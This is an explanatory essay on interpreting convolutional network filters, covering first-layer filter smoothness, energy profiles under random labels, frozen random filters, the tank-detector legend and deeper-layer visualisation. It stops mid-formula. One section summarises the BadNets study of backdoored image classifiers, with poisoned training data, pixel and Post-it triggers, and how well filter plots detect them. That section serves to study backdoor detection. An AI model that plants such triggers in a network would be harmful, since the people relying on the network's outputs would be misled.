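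This is the best-known case of a filter plot leading to a better network, and it is a good one. But it doesn't show which fault mattered. The filter size and the stride changed together. The second layer also got a stride of 2, and full connections replaced the ones that AlexNet had split between its graphics cards in later layers. Separating the effects would take at least two more networks, one with 11×11 filters and a stride of 2 and one with 7×7 filters and a stride of 4. It is quite possible that most of the gain came from the smaller stride, which gives the first layer four times as many positions. (The cost is moderate. Each filter has 147 weights instead of 363, so the layer needs about 1.6 times as many multiplications.)

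The fourth row of the table shows that adding filters to layers 3 to 5 lowered the top-1 error by another 0.9 points, and no plot of the first layer would have suggested that.

### Noisy filters

According to a popular rule of thumb, a well-trained network has smooth filters, and noisy filters mean training was too short or regularisation too weak. Regularisation is any measure that discourages the network from memorising the training data, such as weight decay.

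There is a sensible reason behind the rule. Filters start out as random noise. Training adds a pattern on top, but the gradient has no particular reason to remove noise that doesn't affect the error. Weight decay does remove it, by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. AlexNet's settings allow an estimate of how fast. The learning rate was 0.01 and the weight decay 0.0005, and the training method carried over 90% of each step into the next one, which multiplies the total effect by ten. Each step therefore shrinks the weights by

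0.01 × 0.0005 × 10 = 0.00005, or 0.005%

At this rate, leftover noise halves every 13,900 steps, or about one and a half passes through 1.2 million images in batches of 128. Most of the noise remains after one pass, but only 1% is left after ten. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained for roughly 90 passes, with lower learning rates later on, which was long enough for their filters to become clean. Without weight decay, the noise might never go away, even in an excellent network.

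Before blaming the training, the inspector should rule out weights that failed to load and array dimensions in the wrong order, because both also make filters look noisy. The inspector should then check how the errors on the training and validation images change over time. If both are still falling, the network needs more training. If the training error is low and the validation error is much higher, the network has overfitted, and more weight decay or more data may help. Otherwise, the noise is probably harmless.

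### Does smooth mean well trained?

Experiments support part of the rule. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) measured the smoothness of filters before and after training, with five random starts for each setting. Their score is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights, divided by the total size of the weights, so a lower score means a smoother filter. Untrained filters scored about 1.87, and filters trained on ImageNet or on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 were significantly smoother.

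In the same experiments, Ruderman and colleagues trained networks to recognise distorted copies of digits, and stronger distortions led to smoother filters. When they used random labels, smoothness depended largely on how the network shrank its feature maps, for example by max pooling or a stride. So a layer may be smoother only because the task or architecture is different.

A good filter can have a high score. The edge filter from the worked example scores 12/8 = 1.5, but the line filter from the frequency-response example scores 32/16 = 2, which is rougher than the average random filter, although it is a good line detector. The score also depends on filter size. Random 11×11 filters score about 2.6, so the score can't be used to compare AlexNet with a network that has 3×3 filters.

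Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, ran the experiment that bears most directly on the rule. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 several times, with filters enlarged to 15×15 to make the patterns visible and with weight decay switched off. The only thing they varied was the size of the random starting weights in the filters. Small starting weights led to much smoother filters than large ones, but all the networks reached comparable accuracy on both training and test images. Leftover noise would explain this well, since a small start leaves less of it. Kunin and colleagues explain it by the first layer learning faster relative to the others, and the two explanations are compatible. (Readers who look up the result should know that the caption and the text disagree about which values of the scaling factor α mean small weights. By the text's definition, it is the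 large ones.)

InceptionV1 won the ImageNet competition in 2014, but Olah and colleagues call its first layer "messy" compared with other models. They guess that the gradient didn't reach the early layers very well, because the network predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train. If so, the mess is a sign of a weakness in training. But a few layers later, the same network has working detectors for curves, eyes and the boundaries of objects.

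The opposite case, smooth filters in a less accurate network, is easy to produce with adversarial training. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three standard networks with adversarially trained copies. The first-layer filters of the copies looked much smoother and less varied, and many of their edge detectors had lost their colour. Here is the top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, and on the same images with small changes chosen to cause errors:

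| Architecture | Ordinary images: standard / adversarial training | Altered images: standard / adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% / 39.8% | 0.2% / 22.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% / 43.6% | 0.1% / 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% / 57.9% | 0.4% / 36.1% |

An inspector who chose the AlexNet with the smoother filters would get a network that is much harder to fool but 17 points less accurate on ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues also added random noise to the images and found that the smooth first layer of the adversarially trained AlexNet filtered it out, while the standard network's first layer let it through.

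Smoothing filters after training doesn't help accuracy either. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a test that mixed each first-layer weight of a trained network with its eight neighbours, without retraining. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 85.6% to 81.5% at the mildest setting and to 63.1% at the strongest, while resistance to attacks improved a little. Some of the drop was expected, because the later layers had adapted to the original filters. The method also adds the neighbours' weights instead of averaging them, so a filter with nine equal weights becomes nine times stronger. The test shows that the network was using the fine detail in its filters, but not that a network trained with smooth filters from the start would be worse.

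Smooth filters may well be an advantage in some settings. *Hyper-Convolutions via Implicit Kernels for Medical Imaging* (2022) cites earlier work in which they generalised better. It also describes a design in which a small extra network generates the filter weights. These filters were smooth even when the extra network was large enough to produce rough ones, which the researchers attribute partly to the way such a network learns. But to use smooth filters as a sign of good training, we would need to know that bad training rarely produces them.

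Filters with a perfect pattern don't guarantee high accuracy. Morita and Okuno put fixed, hand-designed Gabor filters in front of several networks and trained them to recognise ten objects, using photographs taken from one distance for training and from three others for testing. With the best set of filters, AlexNet's average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 68.6%, but they found no significant difference for the deeper ResNet18. With the same Gabor filters, which would look flawless in a plot, AlexNet reached 92.6% after training on photographs from 62 cm but only 48.9% after training on photographs from 39.5 cm.

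Even the link between smooth filters and resistance to attacks has exceptions. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), a study of medical images, standard training produced Gabor-like edge detectors in 7×7 filters. Adversarial training replaced them with single bright pixels on an empty background, and stronger attacks during training added checkerboard patterns. Although checkerboards are far from smooth, the networks trained with stronger attacks performed about as well as the others.

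## Why first-layer filters look alike and how little they say about the task

First-layer filters in different convolutional networks resemble each other, and many descriptions treat this as a rule. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, overstates this by writing that the filters always contain oriented edges, plus opposing colours if the images are in colour, whatever the architecture and training data. Chowers and Weiss credit several earlier papers with noticing the resemblance, including *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* by Yosinski and colleagues (2014) and *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015).

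One explanation is that such filters help a network recognise objects. The finest detail in a photograph is often noise, and the coarsest differences often come from lighting, so the network should concentrate on medium-scale detail. Human vision does the same, presumably for these reasons. The other explanation is that photographs have similar statistics everywhere, and gradient descent turns these statistics into similar filters whatever the labels are.

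If the first explanation is right, a layer full of clean stripes is evidence that the network learned to recognise something, but if the second is right, it mainly shows that the network was trained on photographs.

### Edge filters without labels

Long before AlexNet, researchers obtained edge filters from photographs without using any labels. Neighbouring pixels in a natural scene usually have similar values, so much of the information in a grid of pixels is redundant. Barlow and others proposed that the early stages of vision remove this redundancy.

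Olshausen and Field (1996) searched for a set of patterns that could be combined, a few at a time, to build any patch of a natural image. The patterns they found resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) searched for filters whose outputs were as independent as possible, and got edge filters.

So photographs are enough to produce such filters if the program is designed to describe images efficiently. But a classifier is trained only to predict correct labels, so the resemblance of its filters needs a separate explanation.

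### The energy profile

To compare first layers with different numbers of filters, Chowers and Weiss measure how strongly a whole layer responds to each kind of variation in image patches. Calculating this energy profile takes three steps:

1. Cut many patches the size of a filter out of the training images. A 3×3 colour patch is a list of 27 numbers.
2. Find the principal components of these patches. The first component is the pattern with the largest share of the variation, the second is the pattern with the largest share of what remains, and so on up to the 27th. In photographs, the first components are coarse, such as the brightness of the whole patch, and the later ones are finer.
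3. Take the dot product of every filter with each component, and calculate the root mean square over all filters.

For K filters w and a component u of length 1, the profile's value is

e = √( (1/K) × Σ (w · u)² ), summed over all K filters

In a patch of two neighbouring pixels, for example, the values tend to be equal, so the first principal component is (0.71, 0.71), the brightness of the pair, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), the difference between the pixels. A filter with weights 1 and −1 has a dot product of 0 with the first component and 1.41 with the second, so it responds only to differences.

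The similarity of two layers is the correlation coefficient between their profiles. It is 1 if the profiles rise and fall in proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying all the filters of one layer by ten does not change the similarity, and neither does reordering them.

### Nearly the same profile with random labels

Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, a small member of the VGG family with 3×3 filters, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces). These are the average correlations between energy profiles:

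| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| True labels and untrained | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Random labels and untrained | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The networks trained on real labels were most sensitive to detail of medium width, as the first explanation predicts, but so were the networks trained on random labels. No filters should be especially good for recognising categories that don't exist, so usefulness for recognition can't be the reason for the shared profile.

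On all three datasets, replacing every label with a random one changed the profile less than replacing VGG11 with ResNet18. The labels still have some effect, because the correlation between profiles learned with real and random labels is 0.90 to 0.96, lower than the 0.97 to 0.99 between random starts. The correlations with the untrained layers are less informative. The small bumps in an untrained layer's nearly flat profile are due to chance, so their correlation with almost any other profile would be near zero.

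Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared first-layer filters learned from real and random labels. They used a small relative of AlexNet with 200 first-layer filters of 5×5, trained on CIFAR-10. They took the filters learned from random labels as a sign that even a network that has to memorise uses patterns shared by many images. For further evidence, they trained fully connected networks for a single pass from 100 random starts. With random labels, some images were consistently easier to fit than others, by more than chance would explain. When they replaced the images with noise, the differences were no larger than expected by chance.

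### Does a network need this profile?

In another test, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting values, so that its profile stayed flat, and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. This made less difference in deeper networks. In the deepest ones, training and validation accuracy and loss were practically the same as with a trained first layer, because the later layers learned to compensate for the random filters.

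Later layers can compensate for random first-layer filters particularly easily in this network. VGG11 has 64 first-layer filters of 27 weights each, and 27 random filters are almost certainly enough to build any 3×3 colour filter as a weighted sum. Apart from the effect of the ReLU, the second layer can therefore construct any first-layer filter. AlexNet has 96 filters of 363 weights each, so weighted sums of random filters would cover only 96 of 363 dimensions. The test shows that a VGG network can do without trained first-layer filters, but a network with large first-layer filters may not be able to.

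### A formula for the profile

If the profile doesn't come from the task, it must come from the images and the training method. Chowers and Weiss worked out how this happens in a network simple enough to solve exactly, with one layer of filters, no ReLU, and an output that is the average of everything the filters produce.

In this network, each principal component can be followed separately. Let λ be the component's strength in the training patches, η the learning rate, and a the amount of the component in the average filter. Up to constant factors, each training step changes a to

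a − η × (λ²a − b)

where b measures how closely the labels vary with the component. Starting from zero, the value after t steps is

a = b × (1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t) / λ²

If the labels have nothing to do with the component, b would be zero in an infinitely large dataset. In a finite one, there is always some accidental correlation, and its typical size is proportional to λ. This cancels one of the two factors of λ underneath:

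profile ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ²)^t| / λ

The labels have dropped out, so the formula is the same for true and random ones. Here are its values for a learning rate of 0.005:

| Training steps | Coarse component, λ = 10 | Medium, λ = 1 | Fine, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

For the medium component after 100 steps, for example, 0.995 to the power of 100 is 0.61, and (1 − 0.61)/1 = 0.39. Strong components have larger gradients, so the network learns them first. The peak begins at the coarse end and moves towards the fine end as training continues. After 100 steps it is in the middle, as it is in real networks.

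With unlimited training, the profile is proportional to 1/λ. Every component then has the same strength in the layer's output, since 10 × 0.10, 1 × 1 and 0.1 × 10 are all 1. This is whitening, a standard way to remove redundancy from images. It removes the correlation between different positions in the feature maps. Chowers and Weiss found that real networks partly whiten images. In the original images, the correlation between positions 10 pixels apart was above 0.5, and random filters hardly changed it. Trained filters reduced it to about 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to 0.

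### How far to trust the formula

The derivation has two weak points. It assumes that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated, but overlapping patches share pixels, and Chowers and Weiss measured strong correlations at a distance of 10 pixels. The proof also treats the accidental correlation b as nearly equal to its typical size once the dataset is large enough. But more data shrinks the size of b and its scatter at the same rate, so the scatter in the absolute value of b stays at about 76% of the average. The profile of a network with a single output should therefore deviate widely from a smooth curve, though having many outputs may average some of this out.

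The formula nevertheless fits real networks with ReLUs and many layers. Its correlation with their profiles was 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. These figures overstate the fit, because the researchers chose the best-fitting number of steps t for each, and t determines where the peak is.

Two experiments that changed the data are more convincing. In the first, Chowers and Weiss multiplied one component by a constant in every patch, which changes λ but not the component's relation to the labels. The trained profiles changed as the formula predicts, and the profiles trained on true labels still matched those trained on random labels.

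In the second, they kept the CIFAR-10 photographs but made new labels. They ranked the images by the energy of one component, meaning its average squared strength in an image's patches, and divided the ranking into ten equal classes. When the labels were based on the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles from these labels and from random labels dropped to around 0. The drop was larger for components that networks trained on random labels hardly learn.

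A first layer can therefore depend on the task. It usually doesn't, because an object's class is almost uncorrelated with how strongly its photograph contains any single component. In CIFAR-10 and in ten classes of ImageNet, these correlations were close to zero for every class. The second experiment also goes beyond the theory, because the formula is about the components themselves, while the labels depend on their squared strengths, which a network without ReLUs can't compute.

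The results fit earlier work on random labels. According to Chowers and Weiss, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* showed that the variation among first-layer filters has the same principal components as the image patches. That paper also suggests putting this to use by drawing a network's starting weights from a distribution with the patches' covariance. The near-zero correlations with untrained layers contradict a rival account, which held that networks trained on random labels are useful for new tasks because their first layers stay close to their random starting values.

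### Equal profiles, different pictures

Two layers with the same energy profile can look completely different. Take two layers for the two-pixel patches, each with two filters:

| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Layer B | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.71, 0.71 |

Each filter in layer A copies one pixel. Layer B calculates the pair's brightness and the difference between its pixels. B is an orthogonal mix of A: its filters are weighted sums of A's, and the mixing works like a rotation. Such a mix never changes the energy profile. Mixing 64 clean striped filters this way could make each of them look like grainy noise, and the correlation between the old and new profiles would still be exactly 1.

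The filters that Chowers and Weiss print from several ImageNet networks look alike, but their measure is meant to ignore mixing between filters, because the next layer can undo it. Their formula therefore explains which widths of detail a first layer responds to, but not why its filters have stripes. Whitening alone permits any orthogonal mix of the filters. Bell and Sejnowski's program also required independent outputs, and Olshausen and Field's had to use few patterns at a time. These extra requirements singled out edges. In a convolutional network, the ReLU may play a similar role because it acts on each filter's output separately, but an analysis without ReLUs cannot test this.

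### Networks that never learn their filters

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze every filter larger than 1×1 at its random starting values, throughout the network rather than only in the first layer. A 1×1 convolution computes weighted sums of the channels at each position. If it directly follows a convolution with larger filters, the two are equivalent to one convolution whose filters are weighted sums of the larger ones. Training the 1×1 convolutions can therefore build useful filters out of random ones.

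The accuracy lost by freezing depended on whether the architecture has 1×1 convolutions in the right places:

| 1×1 convolutions after the larger filters? | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (for example ResNet-50, MobileNet v2) | 1.6 to 1.9 points | 3.2 to 8.2 points |
| No (for example ResNet-18) | At least 16 points | 35.3 points |

A plot of the first layer would show pure noise both for a ResNet-50 that loses a few points and for a ResNet-18 that loses 35. The layer table is more useful here because it lists the 1×1 convolutions.

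The losses on ImageNet come from one run per network, and they don't show how much the first layer contributed, because the freezing affected all layers. ResNet-50d, a version of ResNet-50 with smaller filters at the start, lost less than ResNet-50, which suggests that filter size in the first layer matters. This agrees with the calculation for AlexNet, in which random filters were a poor substitute for learned ones when the filters were large.

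Gavrikov and Keuper then inserted a 1×1 convolution after every larger convolution in a small ResNet, with no ReLU or normalisation in between. They also gave the network 128 times as many random filters to combine. On CIFAR-10, the version with frozen random filters reached 91.89%, compared with 91.60% for the original network and 91.39% for the enlarged network with trainable filters. Accuracy varied by a few tenths of a point across the four runs of each network, so the frozen network's lead may be due to chance, but freezing clearly did not reduce accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random filters restrict what the network can learn and so reduce overfitting.

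The combined filters of these frozen networks are not random. With enough filters to combine, the variety of patterns in the first layer fell slightly below that of the original network. To see any of this structure, an inspector would have to multiply the two sets of weights together before plotting, much as with batch normalisation.

### Four learning rules and nearly the same filters

If the first layer mostly reflects image statistics and gradient descent, a different training method might produce different filters. Leutenegger (2026) trained a small network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with backpropagation, which is the standard method, and with three methods that are closer to how brains might learn (*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*). The Gabor score in this table is a filter's strongest frequency response divided by its average response,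 so a clearly striped filter scores high.

| Learning rule | Test accuracy | Gabor score |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 1.99 ± 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 1.82 ± 0.36 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4% | 1.79 ± 0.47 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 1.73 ± 0.45 |
| None (untrained) | 10.0% | 1.73 ± 0.45 |

The accuracies come from a later repeat of the training. The spreads overlap so much that you can tell almost nothing from a single filter's score about which rule produced it, or whether the network was trained at all. With many filters, the difference between the averages of 1.99 and 1.73 could still be real. Predictive coding has the same average and spread as no training, which suggests it hardly changed the first layer.

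None of the five networks had oriented stripes. All of them showed patches of opposing colours, including the one with 75% accuracy, so Shahroudnejad's "always" is wrong even for ordinary training on photographs. But the network and the dataset were small, and Leutenegger calls the score a coarse measure. The paper's title refers to a comparison with brain scans. According to a revision note, the result of that comparison depends on the choice of analysis, but this doesn't affect the filter scores.

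### A training signal that may have changed the first layer

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report a case where the training signal seems to have mattered. They started with a teacher network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. An event camera registers only changes in brightness, so it captures mostly outlines. They then trained a ResNet-34, the student, on the ordinary colour photographs to reproduce the teacher's class probabilities.

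The table compares three networks. One was trained on the true labels, one student learned from both the labels and the teacher, and another student learned from the teacher alone. The first two columns of numbers describe the 64 first-layer filters. The last column gives the share of decisions based on shape when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture.

| Training signal | Correlation between colour channels | Correlation between neighbouring weights | ImageNet accuracy | Decisions by shape |
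|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.549 | 0.391 | 73.9% | 21% |
| True labels and teacher | 0.544 | 0.398 | 69.7% | 38% |
| Teacher only | 0.747 | 0.575 | 53.5% | 49% |

The student that learned only from the teacher has much smoother, less colourful filters. It is also 20 points less accurate, so it is another example of a weaker network with smooth filters.

The event camera may not be the cause. This student saw only plain, centred views of the photographs, while the network with true labels saw randomly cropped and enlarged views with altered colours and erased rectangles. Kihara and colleagues argue that leaving out such alterations would not by itself make filters smooth. But enlarging a crop changes the statistics of its patches, and according to Chowers and Weiss's formula, these statistics determine the profile. Training a network on the plain views with true labels would separate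 the effect of the views from that of the event camera.

The student that learned from both sources relied on shape almost twice as often as the ordinary network. It was also more accurate on greyscale images (64.6% against 62.4%), though less accurate on colour ones. Yet the first layer, which is the easiest part of the network to plot, showed almost no trace of this large change in behaviour. Its statistics were practically the same as those of the ordinary network's first layer.

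### The tank detector

In the tank story, the network relied on a shortcut, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s, and finds no original report. The versions contradict each other on whether the network was separating tanks from empty forest or American tanks from Russian ones, and on whether it learned the weather or the time of day from the angle of the shadows. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, one roll of film had come out darker than the other.

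The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email quoted in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin describes a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. Shaikh's version reverses the weather. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the researchers had in fact assembled their training data in a way that avoided the problem.

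Something similar happened to the story of a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The network existed, but Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose in 2016 to test whether people would notice.

If the tank detector had existed, a plot of its first-layer filters would probably not have exposed the mistake. If all the photographs with tanks were cloudy and all the others were clear, the labels "tank" and "cloudy" would be identical for every training image. A programmer who wanted a cloud detector would have run the same training and got the same filters. The two tasks differ only on photographs that the network has not seen.

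The weather could still affect the first layer. Sunny photographs are brighter and have harder shadows, so labels that follow the weather may well be related to the energy of some components, and labels related to component energy did change the profile in Chowers and Weiss's experiment. To notice such a change, an inspector would need the normal profile for these photographs, which they could get by training a copy of the network on the same images with random labels. A large difference between the two profiles would suggest that the labels depend on simple contrast or brightness, which is suspicious for tanks but normal for types of fabric. It would not show that the weather was the cause, and nobody seems to have tried this check on a realistic shortcut.

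### Looking for a known backdoor

A backdoor is a shortcut that someone deliberately puts into a network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained networks that work normally unless an image contains a certain trigger. They knew exactly what the trigger was, so they could look for it in the filters.

Their first network recognises handwritten digits and has 16 first-layer filters, each 5×5. They added copies of training images with a trigger and wrong labels, so that a 3 with the trigger counted as a 4, for example. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. With the single-pixel trigger, the network's error rate on normal digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a clean network. It gave the attacker's answer for over 99% of the images with the trigger. Testing on normal images would not have revealed the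 attack, and neither would the layer table, because the architecture was unchanged.

In the filter plots for both the single-pixel and the pattern version, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed dedicated to the trigger. However, they knew what to look for, and the figure includes no filters from a clean network for comparison. Someone who did not know about the trigger might have thought a filter that detects a bright dot was harmless, especially since a filter is applied across the whole image and so doesn't reveal that the trigger is in a corner.

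The second, more realistic network finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs, and its first layer has 96 colour filters of 7×7. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the sign. With any of these triggers, the network classified at least 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it.

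This time Gu and colleagues found no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger. They think this is partly because the signs, and the triggers on them, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network builds its trigger detector over several layers. The yellow square may not need new first-layer filters, because US warning signs are also yellow and even a network without the backdoor has to respond to yellow patches and straight edges.

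The backdoor also survived when the researchers retrained the fully connected layers for Swedish signs, as someone who downloads a ready-made model might do. Accuracy was 74.9% on normal images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. They found the detector in the last convolutional layer by comparing average activations on images with and without the trigger. Three groups of units there were active only when the trigger was present. An inspector who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't make this comparison.

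## Looking at filters beyond the first layer

The traffic-sign backdoor left no visible trace in the first layer, and its detector turned up in the last convolutional layer. A first-layer plot misses almost all of a network's parameters:

| Network | First-layer parameters | All parameters | Share of all | Share of convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 320 | 1,199,882 | 0.03% | 1.7% |
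| AlexNet | 34,944 | 60,965,224 | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 9,408 | 25,557,032 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| VGG-16 | 1,792 | 138,357,544 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

All information about the image has to pass through the first layer, so this layer matters more than you would expect from its small share of the trained numbers. But in each of the four networks, a plot of the first layer leaves out more than 99.9% of those numbers.

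### Why deeper filters don't make readable pictures

The digit classifier's second layer has 64 filters, each 32 channels deep, which makes 2,048 slices of nine weights each. AlexNet's third layer has 98,304 slices. The largest convolutional layers in VGG-16 have 262,144 each. Looking at each slice in one of those layers for a second would take three days.

The inspector would learn little from most slices anyway, because they apply to learned feature maps instead of colours. In the first layer, a slice with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right detects vertical edges. In the second layer, the same slice might be applied to a feature map of horizontal edges, where it would respond where an edge stops. The filter also adds up the results of 32 slices before the ReLU, so the effect of each slice depends on the others. With random weights, about 128 of the 2,048 slices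 would pass the earlier test for edge detectors.

The order and scale of the channels are arbitrary too. Take a second-layer filter that reads two channels at two neighbouring positions. Here are three versions of the same network, with the values in each channel and the weights that multiply them:

| Version | Channel 1: values, weights | Channel 2: values, weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 2), (3, −3) | (4, 0), (1, 1) | 9 + 4 = 13 |
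| Channels swapped | (4, 0), (1, 1) | (5, 2), (3, −3) | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Channel 1 ten times larger | (50, 20), (0.3, −0.3) | (4, 0), (1, 1) | 9 + 4 = 13 |

We get the second version by exchanging two first-layer filters and their matching slices. For the third, we multiply one first-layer filter and its bias by ten and divide the matching slice by ten. This works for any positive factor, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. All three versions give the same output for every image, but their plots differ. If the plots show channel 1 in red and channel 2 in green, swapping the channels exchanges those colours. In the third version, the slice that had the largest weights is now the faintest.

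The digit classifier's 32 channels can be in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders, so channel 17 in one trained copy has no particular relation to channel 17 in another. Comparing the sizes of the weights in two slices is also risky unless the inspector knows how large the values in their channels usually are. The first layer's input doesn't have either problem, since red, green and blue arrive in a fixed order and on a known scale.

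### Merging the channels into three groups

*Visualizing Weights* offers several remedies, and the easiest is to reduce the input channels to three, which can then serve as the red, green and blue of a picture. The method is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which looks for channels that a filter uses in the same way. Here is a made-up filter with three positions and four input channels:

```
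            a    b    c    d
left        2    4    0    0
middle      0    0    1    3
right      -2   -4    0    0
```

The filter always weights b twice as strongly as a, and d three times as strongly as c, so two groups of channels, (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), are enough to describe it. The picture for the first group is (2, 0, −2), an edge, and the picture for the second is (0, 1, 0), a spot. Multiplying each picture by its group and adding the results recovers all 12 weights.

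Real filters don't split up so neatly, so the algorithm searches for the groups and pictures that give the smallest error. The groups can't contain negative numbers, which stops channels within a group from cancelling each other. *Visualizing Weights* recommends a one-sided version in which the pictures can still contain negative numbers, so the plot distinguishes weights that raise the output from weights that lower it.

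The resulting pictures for ten units with 5×5 filters in a deep layer of InceptionV1 have a clear spatial structure. Voss and colleagues consider this an easy check that the units are learning something, though it gives little information about their role. The colours represent groups of channels, not colours in the photograph.

Three groups can be enough because the slices of a filter tend to repeat each other. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) found that many filters in trained versions of VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50 consist of one pattern, which the paper calls a blueprint, at different strengths in different channels. When a filter's slices don't share a pattern, the picture may leave out most of the filter, so the caption should give the share of the squared weights that the three groups reproduce.

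NMF doesn't remove the scale problem either. If a channel's values are ten times smaller and its weights ten times larger, the network's output is the same, but errors in reproducing that channel's weights count much more in the factorization. Multiplying each slice by the typical size of its channel's values corrects this, but measuring that size requires images.

### Horizontal bands in the last layers

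NMF pictures also make it easy to recognise the harmless bands that can appear when a network uses global average pooling, which averages each final feature map down to one number. Many networks, including InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, end with this step. According to *Visualizing Weights*, all the weights in the last few layers of such networks form horizontal bands. Each row of a filter has nearly the same colour from left to right, and the colour changes from row to row. The article shows eight such units from InceptionV1.

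The bands plausibly result from averaging, though someone who expected spots and edges might take them for a fault. Averaging discards all information about position, so the network has to use the arrangement of an object's parts before that step. In photographs, the vertical arrangement of things tends to be more consistent than the horizontal arrangement. The digit classifier and AlexNet have fully connected layers that keep track of position, so bands in their last convolutional layers would be more surprising.

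### Labelling the channels

To find out what a unit does, the inspector has to know what its input channels respond to. Voss and colleagues label them with feature visualisations, which are images computed to excite a chosen unit strongly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the unit to explain.
2. Find the input channels with the largest weights to it.
3. Draw the slice for each of these channels as an ordinary two-dimensional plot.
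4. Put a feature visualisation of the input channel beside each slice, and one of the chosen unit beside the whole set.

If a slice has positive weights at the top and is correctly labeled with a picture of car windows, then windows near the top raise the unit's output.

A variant computes a single image for each position in the filter, using the combination of channels given by all the weights there. For a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars, the grid of images has windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. Deep filters are rarely easier to read than this. The grid is less reliable if one position responds to several very different things, because a single image can't show them all.

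The labels also work for groups of channels. InceptionV1 has units called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth areas on the other. NMF describes six of them well with only two groups, one for fine texture and one for coarse. The six units differ mainly in where they respond to each kind.

Starting with the largest weights leaves out a long tail of small ones. *Visualizing Weights* says that nobody knows how much of the computation is in this tail, and suggests that it could be important for units that respond to several unrelated things. A weight may also be small only because its channel has large values, as in the two-channel example.

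### Multiplying weights across layers

Sometimes the interesting connection is between units two or more layers apart. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to black-and-white patches. Its strongest inputs are detectors that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones, which by themselves don't show how it treats the centre of the patch. To see the combined effect, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of adjacent layers to get what they call expanded weights. Without the ReLU, the effect of an early channel i on a late unit k is

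expanded weight = Σ (weight from i to j) × (weight from j to k), summed over all channels j in between

The expanded weights show that this unit detects an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights are particularly useful for skipping a bottleneck layer. Each of its few channels often has several unrelated meanings, so the connection to the wider layer before the bottleneck is easier to interpret. The software calculates expanded weights as a gradient with the ReLUs removed.

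However, leaving out the ReLU can hide a strong effect completely. Boundary detectors in InceptionV1 respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. A simplified version takes the amounts of fine texture on the left, L, and on the right, R, and uses two intermediate units:

A = ReLU(L − R)

B = ReLU(R − L)

output = A + B

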